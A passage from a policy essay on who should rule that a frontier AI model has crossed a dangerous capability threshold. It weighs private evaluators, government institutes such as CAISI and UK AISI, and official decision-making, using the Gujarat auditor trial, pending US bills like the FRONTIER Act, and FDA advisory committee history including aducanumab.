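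State officials may not see the finding in full either. The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before sending it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the unredacted version, but DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see it.

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent external evaluators assess their models, including after a model goes on the market. The two main exceptions are for models that meet the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe" to another model, and for developers that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. Signing is voluntary, although signatories gain a presumption that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues listed Meta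 and Chinese companies among those that had not signed by January 2026.

The exception for a lack of evaluators could matter a great deal. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people outside the developers worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Even when a developer finds an evaluator, the developer still decides under the Code whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

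### Dependence on the developer

The main objection to private rulings is that evaluators need developers more than developers need any particular evaluator. A developer can pay the evaluator's fees, give it access to the model and decide whether to invite it back. This can affect a ruling even if nobody makes a threat. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger their access to future models.

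A ban on paying for a favourable result, like the one in SB 813, addresses only the most obvious form of the problem. An evaluator that stopped a major training run could still be paid in full but never be hired by that developer again. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a light audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the most demanding kind would cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer but could keep a small evaluator in business. Giving evaluators the final decision would make the problem worse, because developers would have much more to gain from choosing a lenient evaluator.

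The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they have selected. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models, but companies do choose the private evaluators. They will also choose the auditors they promised to hire under the White House accord.

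A compromised evaluator could be worse than no evaluator. The public knows to discount a developer's claim that its own model is below a threshold, but might trust the same claim from an accredited outsider. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Evidence from Gujarat

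There is good experimental evidence on this problem from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing rules, certain factories had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with several changes:

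- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose its own.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff carried out back-checks, in which they repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as one might expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

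Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The average effect is modest, but it shows that honest reports can change what a company does as well as what outsiders know about it.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can be badly wrong in the clients' favour, and that changing their incentives can help a lot. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the factories received all the changes together. AI evaluators may also care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did, since many joined the field because they worry about AI. But measuring smoke is much easier than deciding whether a model could automate AI research, and difficult judgements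 leave more room for bias.

### Could the same remedies work for AI?

Random assignment would be the hardest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. A lottery works best when many evaluators can do the same job, but SecureBio could not easily replace Irregular on a cyber evaluation. If only two or three organisations were qualified to judge a threshold, a developer would soon have a relationship with all of them. Random assignment would still prevent the developer from picking the most lenient one, which probably matters more.

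Pooled fees look more practical. Developers could pay a levy into a fund controlled by a regulator or another outside body. Brundage and colleagues also suggest payments from insurers, which have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, or from businesses that use AI in sensitive work. They think even a small levy could greatly expand the field. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would combine funding with accreditation.

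Back-checks would need some adjustment for AI audits. The oversight body could give a second team the same access and have it repeat part of an audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. In Gujarat, a large gap between two readings taken close together was a good sign that the first was false. With an AI model, a gap might instead mean that the second team was better at elicitation and got the model to do something the first had honestly missed. Punishing the first team for that would be unfair, but the back-check would still have caught a missed crossing, which matters more than assigning blame.

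None of these remedies would stop a developer from refusing access to its next model. Gujarat's factories could not refuse audits, because the law required them. A frontier developer can usually turn an evaluator away, or offer so little access that a ruling would be worthless. Even an evaluator with guaranteed funding would have a reason to keep the developer happy if its access were not guaranteed, so evaluators probably need a legal right of access as well as financial independence.

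The Gujarat auditors also never had the power to shut a factory. They reported to a public regulator, which could act on their findings. The trial therefore supports making private evaluators independent of the companies they assess, but it supports letting them order a halt much less strongly. Alaga and Schuett, whose design gave a private auditor the most power, had doubts about leaving enforcement of a pause to the private sector. They thought democratic institutions should be involved if a model's capabilities seriously threatened public safety.

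## The view that a government institute should decide

Some people want a public body that tests AI models, such as CAISI or UK AISI, to have the legal authority to decide when a threshold has been crossed. They argue that private evaluators are weak because a developer can refuse them access. A state can require every developer on its territory to hand over a model for testing, and can fine or prosecute one that refuses to pause. It can also make several companies pause at once, which would address much of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, though not its worry about foreign rivals.

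Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model significantly increases an existing danger, so whoever applies it needs to know which groups are trying to make a pathogen, where they get stuck, and which software flaws foreign hackers already exploit. Much of that information is classified. An evaluator without it might clear a model that supplies the step a real group is missing.

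A government institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need the developer's fees. The Gujarat trial suggests this independence matters a lot. But an institute that tests models by voluntary agreement still depends on companies to keep agreeing.

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. Their letter, which is on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), urged senators to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The signatories also called for mandatory, independent audits. They did not say who should decide whether a model had failed. A law could require government standards and independent audits and still let the developer decide whether its model had crossed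 a threshold.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Berkeley researchers Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) wrote that "private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'". Google had reported that one of its Gemini models had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and they found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do about it. They noted that food and drug regulation does not let manufacturers be the sole judges of their own products. But they wanted academics and civil society involved as well as governments, so they only partly support the view that a government institute should decide.

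### What the institutes can do today

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can make a binding ruling. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 and said at the time that the institute was not a regulator. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, and both tested GPT-5.5 in 2026. In all three cases, the developer decided whether to release the model.

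CAISI's legal position is also fragile. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A later secretary could presumably change its job or abolish it without asking Congress. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have written the centre into law.

If CAISI announced just before a launch that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer could ignore the finding and decline to share its next model. So the argument for a government ruling supports giving the institutes new powers much more than it supports relying on them as they are.

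The usual practical objection is that a government can't hire enough good people because AI companies pay far more. This was one reason Brundage and colleagues wanted a non-profit to supervise auditors. A small team can still find serious problems, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but clearing a model takes more effort. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, while concluding that a model lacks some ability requires many failed attempts by people who would probably have succeeded if success were possible. An understaffed institute would therefore find it easier to justify a halt than a clearance, and under a rule-out standard it might hold up harmless models because it lacked the staff to clear them.

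### Who restricted GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government limited access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House and the Commerce Department made the decisions, not a testing institute acting in its own name.

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month when the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to release the model only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, but said it would have preferred a different kind of release.

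About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts of who chose them differ slightly. In a public statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. CEO Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

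The end of the restriction was just as ambiguous. In early July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) said the administration had lifted the limits, but a White House official denied that it had given OpenAI a "green light", because the company didn't need one. OpenAI had complied with the White House's request, and the government had at least some say over who could use the model, but nobody took responsibility for clearing it. If GPT-5.6 had then caused a disaster, OpenAI could have pointed to the government's review, and the government could have said it had never approved the model.

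There was no settled standard for the model to meet. When the request came, the administration was still building the voluntary 30-day review process that President Trump had ordered that month, and even when finished, that process would produce advice, not a ruling. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI did not want the GPT-5.6 arrangement to become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer networks.

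Anthropic had less choice when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days. In a letter of 4 August, senators criticised the episode, writing that the department had relied on a rarely used authority and cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

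The government forced two commercial models offline in less than a day in this case, although critics of government rulings often worry about slow procedure. It could move that fast because it apparently didn't have to publish a standard or explain itself in public first. The order concerned a weakness in the safeguards and who could use the models, so it wasn't a ruling on a capability threshold. But it shows that the US government can already force a model off the market. A new law would therefore have to restrain that power as well as add to it.

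### Who would make the finding under the bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several laws in 2026 that would give the government more access to models or more power to stop them. Three of them give quite different answers to the question of who decides that a model is too dangerous:

| Proposal | Who makes the finding? | Standard | Time limit | Appeal | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
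| Senator Warner's July bill | Nobody makes a binding one; the National Security Agency (NSA) offers guidance | Testing applies to models that do well at tasks posing a "serious risk" to the country | NSA gets the model at least 21 days before release | No ruling to appeal | Introduced; a Republican objection blocked a later Warner bill on 29 September |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The government, with its exact powers under negotiation | Whether a model is unsafe, alongside a duty to guard against catastrophic risks | None announced | Federal court | Talks at a standstill in late September, with no published text |
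| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which is renewable | A hearing in the department, then federal court | Introduced in the House and referred to two committees on 23 July |

Senator Mark Warner's July bill would make testing compulsory. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), its main requirement is that developers give the NSA, the government's electronic spy agency, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and details of how it runs. Developers that didn't would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. But the law firm King & Spalding points out that developers would not need approval before release and would not have to fix anything the NSA found.

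The bill text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Applying this definition requires a small threshold ruling, because someone has to decide whether a model fits it before anyone tests the model. If developers made that decision, they could avoid the test by concluding that their models weren't dangerous enough to need one.

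The default when the time runs out matters even more than the length of the window. Under the July bill, a developer could release its model on day 22, even if the NSA had found something alarming on day 20. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the regulator approves it. American merger law is somewhere in between. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then go ahead unless officials demand more information or sue.

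A slow evaluator has the same effect as one that misses a crossing if the developer can proceed by default when the deadline passes, and the same effect as one that orders a false halt if the developer has to wait. The merger system might be a reasonable model for most AI releases, since officials can extend the wait when something looks wrong, but harmless products can go ahead without formal clearance. It would work badly if the institute had too few staff to tell within 30 days which models needed a longer review.

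Warner's later proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would have required access 45 days before release, more than twice as long as in the July bill. Extra time is of limited use, though, if a developer can ignore the result. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz blocked it. Two days later, Warner said he would keep trying.

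Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was then negotiating a different bill with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

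The Senate draft might also shift the burden of proof from the government to developers. Negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer that had to produce such proof would be in a much weaker position than one that could wait for the government to demonstrate a danger. However, a company might prove that it had taken reasonable precautions without showing that its model was below a threshold.

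By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could now consider a bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee as members prepared for the new Congress.

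Other members of Congress would put different departments in charge. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. The department would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan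 moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the senators were still pressing for a vote a year later.

### How a halt would work under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after releasing their draft of the Great American AI Act. It is the most detailed of the American proposals on how a government would stop a model. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a procedure with strict deadlines:

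1. The largest developers have to retain a private verifier with a government licence. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
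3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, giving written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

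An order can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. This is a big advantage over laws that apply only when a product is about to launch, because a model can cross a threshold during training, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the forbidden model's outputs, so a developer could not get around a halt by copying the model. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Those penalties are much more likely to influence a frontier developer than the $1 million fine in Illinois.

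The standard is about risk, so a model that crossed a capability threshold but had excellent safeguards might not meet it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as through help with a weapon or a model evading its developer's control. These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, which start at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.

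The standard may be looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of harm that is still far off. A Secretary could argue that any model able to help build a biological weapon poses such a risk as soon as it exists. A court might well prefer a narrower reading, and a developer facing a long halt would ask for one.

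The deadlines protect developers from an indefinite halt, but they could also leave a careful government too little time. If a developer waits the full 10 days to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, 40 days have passed. The provisional order lapses on day 45, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, so five days remain to issue it. If the Secretary misses that date, the developer can resume, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order without materially different facts. In a dispute over whether a model can automate AI research, 45 days would be short for a department that had to repeat the developer's tests.

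The hearing also complicates the argument about classified information, because the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". If the case for a halt depended on a spy's report about a terrorist group, the government would have to share the report with the company, perhaps through employees with security clearances, or make its case without it.

The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules and license the verifiers, but the finding is made by the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary and can then disagree. The section on emergency orders gives no role to CAISI. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant testing methods the department has published, but the bill does not say that the result is binding. The FRONTIER Act therefore gives the decision to a politician with technical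 advisers rather than to an institute.

The bill also misses some developers. A developer needs a verifier only if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company with enormous investment and few sales could train an advanced model without a verifier, and the Secretary might not learn of a crossing in time. The wider category of frontier models is defined by computing power and starts above 10²⁶ operations. As methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, but the bill lets the Under Secretary raise that number and not lower it.

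A developer can contest a halt under the emergency procedure, but the section provides no similar route for a verifier or a member of the public who thinks the Secretary has wrongly refused to order one. As a result, a mistaken halt is easier to correct than a missed threshold crossing.

The sponsors tried to prevent a repeat of the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), their procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a lesser security concern could argue that the limit didn't apply. A narrow jailbreak might count as such a concern, and the government would then have more freedom to act on a small danger than on a large one.

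### Tying a pause to an institute's finding

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty goes much further in letting technical institutes decide. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten set out a version in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Countries would agree on an amount of computing power above which AI development needed close oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

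The condition might make such a treaty easier to sign than an immediate ban. A government that doubted the danger could agree, believing the institutes would never find it, and one that took the danger seriously would get a commitment before the crisis arrived. But the sceptical government would also have a reason to keep its institute small or compliant, since a weak institute would be less likely to find the condition met. Settling disagreements between institutes from rival countries would also be difficult.

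The treaty would need laws in each country that make developers obey a pause too, and today's institutes have no power to enforce one. The institutes would also have to decide how much risk was unacceptable. Testers can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but testing cannot determine how much of that danger a country should accept in return for the model's benefits.

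## The view that evaluators should advise and officials should decide

Supporters of this view think evaluators should report what a model can do and how confident they are in that finding. They want an accountable official to decide whether work has to stop, because they see that decision as political and testing as a technical job.

Suppose testers find that a model would double a small terrorist group's chance of making a dangerous pathogen. A halt might prevent that, but it might also delay new medicines, keep a useful tool from people who defend hospital networks and give a foreign rival time to catch up. The testers have no special expertise in weighing these effects against each other, and voters can't remove them if they choose badly. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to an official, the Commerce Secretary.

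Some evaluators might prefer not to make the final decision, because an institute that had cleared a model would have a reason to play down later evidence against that decision. If it had only reported test results, it could revise them more easily.

In practice, the technical question is hard to separate from the question of consequences. When the evidence is unclear, as METR found at Anthropic, the verdict depends on how much doubt is acceptable, and that depends on how bad a false alarm or a missed crossing would be. An evaluator could leave that judgment to the official by reporting a probability instead of a verdict, but reliable probabilities will be hard to produce for dangers that have never occurred.

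People set capability thresholds in advance partly to avoid arguing about the downsides of a pause when a valuable model is nearly ready and its developer is lobbying to release it. An official who weighs those downsides afresh each time reopens the argument under that same pressure. Supporters of this view can fairly reply that a threshold set two years earlier may be in the wrong place, and that someone needs the authority to say so. But crossing a threshold would then lead to a decision about whether to pause, which might not result in a pause.

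The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked roughly this way for decades. It asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and then makes its own decision, so there is a long record of how often officials overrule their advisers and what happens when they do.

### How the FDA's committees work

Most voting members are scientists or doctors, and others represent patients, consumers or industry. Candidates apply or are nominated, and must show expertise in the committee's field and an ability to interpret complex data, according to an FDA recruitment notice (2026). Members serve on a continuing basis, but the agency can add temporary voters for a particular meeting. Career staff traditionally handled the appointments.

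Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that the FDA screens members for conflicts of interest before they meet. It can waive a conflict, and some members have taken part despite continuing relationships with affected companies. The FDA writes the questions, and members normally vote on at least one. They discuss the questions for 5 to 18 hours, sometimes over several days. The law requires nearly all meetings to be public, and outsiders can often comment.

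An advisory committee's vote doesn't bind the FDA, which can approve a drug that every member opposed. The agency also decides case by case whether to consult a committee.

### How often the agency disagrees

Two studies have compared the committees' votes with what the FDA did afterwards, and at first they seem to contradict each other.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a committee voted. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. It was more restrictive than its advisers in 75% of those cases and less restrictive in the rest. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided and when the vote was about a safety measure. The researchers found no association between disagreement and media coverage or members' conflicts of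 interest.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings about prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes they could assess, but when it disagreed about a new drug, it usually approved one that its advisers had voted against. Their figures at two different dates help to explain the conflict with the earlier study:

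| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The totals fall because the later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved 8 that they opposed. The FDA was therefore more cautious than its advisers in 73% of the disagreements, almost the same share as Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022, it was holding back only 5 drugs that they supported and had approved 20 that they opposed. Daval and colleagues point out that the earlier research followed each drug for only a year. The FDA often seems to take longer than its advisers would like, and then to approve some of the drugs they rejected.

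Many of those late approvals weren't really overrides. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, which is long enough for new evidence to arrive. But the agency rarely asked the committee to look at that evidence, and held a second vote on only eight drugs in the whole period.

The 88% figure is also weak evidence that the committees have much influence. The FDA may follow good advice, or its advisers may be good at predicting what it already plans to do. Daval and colleagues mention a third possibility, that the agency sets up meetings to favour the decision it wants. The FDA also consulted the committees less over time, holding 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

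### Aducanumab

The best-known override concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen began two large trials in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen and the FDA then reexamined the incomplete data. One trial, Study 302, now seemed to show a benefit, but the other, Study 301, did not.

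Staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce later spent 18 months investigating what happened. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), documents at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a single year. FDA statisticians raised doubts about the analysis, and around October 2019 the joint working group stopped inviting them.

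The FDA normally writes a briefing for committee members separate from the company's. For aducanumab, it wrote one document together with Biogen, which it had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review later found that their view had not received equal weight in the document and that a joint briefing was inappropriate when the agency's staff disagreed so much.

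The committee met on 6 November 2020. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) asked members to judge Study 302 "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", which meant setting aside the trial that had failed. Medthority's *FDA Advisory Committee negative towards aducanumab treatment for mild Alzheimer's disease* (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* give the results of the four votes:

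| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does Study 302 alone provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, another trial, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all this, can Study 302 be the main evidence for the drug? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

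Members also criticised the FDA for presenting the analyses in a biased way, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020).

For nine months, the FDA considered aducanumab for ordinary approval, which requires evidence that a drug helps patients. In April 2021, an internal council responded unfavourably. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. This route requires evidence that a drug changes a biological marker in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which the company must confirm afterwards. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaque, a protein build-up in the brain. The FDA approved it on 7 June 2021 and gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial.

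The FDA never asked the committee about accelerated approval. On the day of the approval, the head of the agency's neuroscience office wrote to the committee's chair to explain the decision. The memo, Dunn (2021), *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, acknowledges that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval because its meeting had focused on clinical benefit. The closest question was the third, on which five members saw strong evidence of a biological effect and six were uncertain. But a drug can remove plaque without improving patients' thinking, and nobody asked the members whether removing plaque predicted such an improvement, so the FDA approved the drug on a different question rather than rejecting their answer.

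Three members resigned within weeks, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". In July, the FDA narrowed the drug's label to patients at an early stage of the disease. Its acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate, according to Advisory Board's *Acting FDA Commissioner calls for investigation into controversial Alzheimer's drug approval* (2021). BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reported that the inspector general eventually named aducanumab as one of three drugs the FDA had approved despite the concerns of its reviewers, its advisers or both.

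Buyers did more than investigators to limit the drug's use. Several large hospitals and insurers refused it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had imagined peak sales of $18 billion a year but earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. It withdrew aducanumab in January 2024, according to AJMC (2025).

The FDA's reasoning about plaque was not absurd. In September 2022, another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, slowed the disease in a large trial, although a third, gantenerumab, failed two months later. Aducanumab might have helped some patients. But the FDA didn't have good evidence of that in 2021, and it lost some trust by acting as though the committee's doubts no longer mattered. In Fortune (2022), Aaron Kesselheim, one of the members who left, said that steps like this damage the agency's credibility.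 (He is also one of the researchers behind the 2023 study of committee votes.)

### Changes since 2025

Lawrence (2026) reported in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that the FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before. The health department had fired most of the staff who knew how to run them. According to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*, the FDA's head of drug regulation said in September 2025 that he didn't think committees needed to review individual drugs, though the department insisted they remained a "critical tool".

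The FDA also overruled its advisers more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites an investment bank's count of three disagreements in seven votes (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Two of the three were approvals after negative votes. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, but the fall in meetings is hard to dismiss.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary partly replaced the committees with "expert panels". Panellists gave short individual talks, did not vote and were not screened for conflicts of interest beforehand. Craven reports that Daval and Kesselheim argued that the agency seemed to pick speakers whose views it already knew and to ask for advice after making up its mind. Makary nevertheless said that the FDA had changed the warnings on menopause drugs based on one of these panels.

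The committees began meeting again on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap. Makary resigned in May. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, restored routine use of the committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). But three officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members. Diamantas then resigned too, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper (2026), *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*), so his revival of the committees may not last.

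In July 2026, an FDA advisory committee considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to make custom medicines from seven peptides, short chains of amino acids popular with wellness influencers. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the FDA, was an enthusiastic supporter of peptides. Eight of the committee's 14 members were his recent appointees, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The (Pep)Tides Turn*. OrthoAtlanta's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* cites a newspaper report that six of those eight had sold peptide products. The health department said every member had passed the usual ethics review.

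FDA scientists recommended against the peptides because of doubts about their safety and effectiveness. The committee backed six of the seven anyway, one by 8 votes to 6. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, notes that nobody had rigorously tested the four peptides from the first day for their supposed uses. With aducanumab, officials had to overrule their advisers to get the result they wanted, whereas if Kennedy wanted to lift the restrictions on peptides, he could now say he was following expert advice.

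### What this means for a pause

A public vote makes it harder for an official to overrule the evaluators, but the official can still do so. Even after the FDA overruled its advisers on aducanumab, their objections gave hospitals and insurers good reasons to refuse the drug. AI customers can't be relied on to do the same, because a business that uses a dangerous model may get most of the benefit and little of the risk, whereas a patient who takes a bad drug suffers the harm personally. And if a developer is still training a model or using it only internally, there are no outside customers to refuse it.

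Whoever drafts the question also has a lot of power, because an honest evaluator's answer to the same evidence could support either decision, depending on the wording. Suppose an official asks an evaluator whether tests have shown that a model can automate AI research. If the evidence is mixed, a careful evaluator would say no, and the official could clear the model. If the official instead asked whether the evaluator could rule out that ability, the evaluator would again say no, but under a rule-out standard work on the model would have to stop.

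The evidence that wording changes votes is weaker than this example might suggest. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's questions varied a great deal, but left the effect on votes for future research. With aducanumab, the FDA chose favourable wording and the committee still voted against the drug. The agency then approved it on grounds the committee had never considered. A law on AI pauses could prevent this by setting the final question, letting evaluators add their own, and requiring officials to return to the evaluators before relying on a new argument. Officials should also have to consult them again when a developer asks to resume work on a halted model because it has added safeguards. The FDA's advisers rarely got a second look, and officials can easily set aside an old warning if nobody has to check whether it still holds.

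None of this helps much if the official can choose friendly advisers. The peptide panel met in public and voted on written questions, so good procedure alone is not enough. Long fixed terms for advisers would help, and so would splitting the appointments among several bodies. A panel is easier to fill with allies when there are few qualified AI evaluators, because removing three or four people could change the result.

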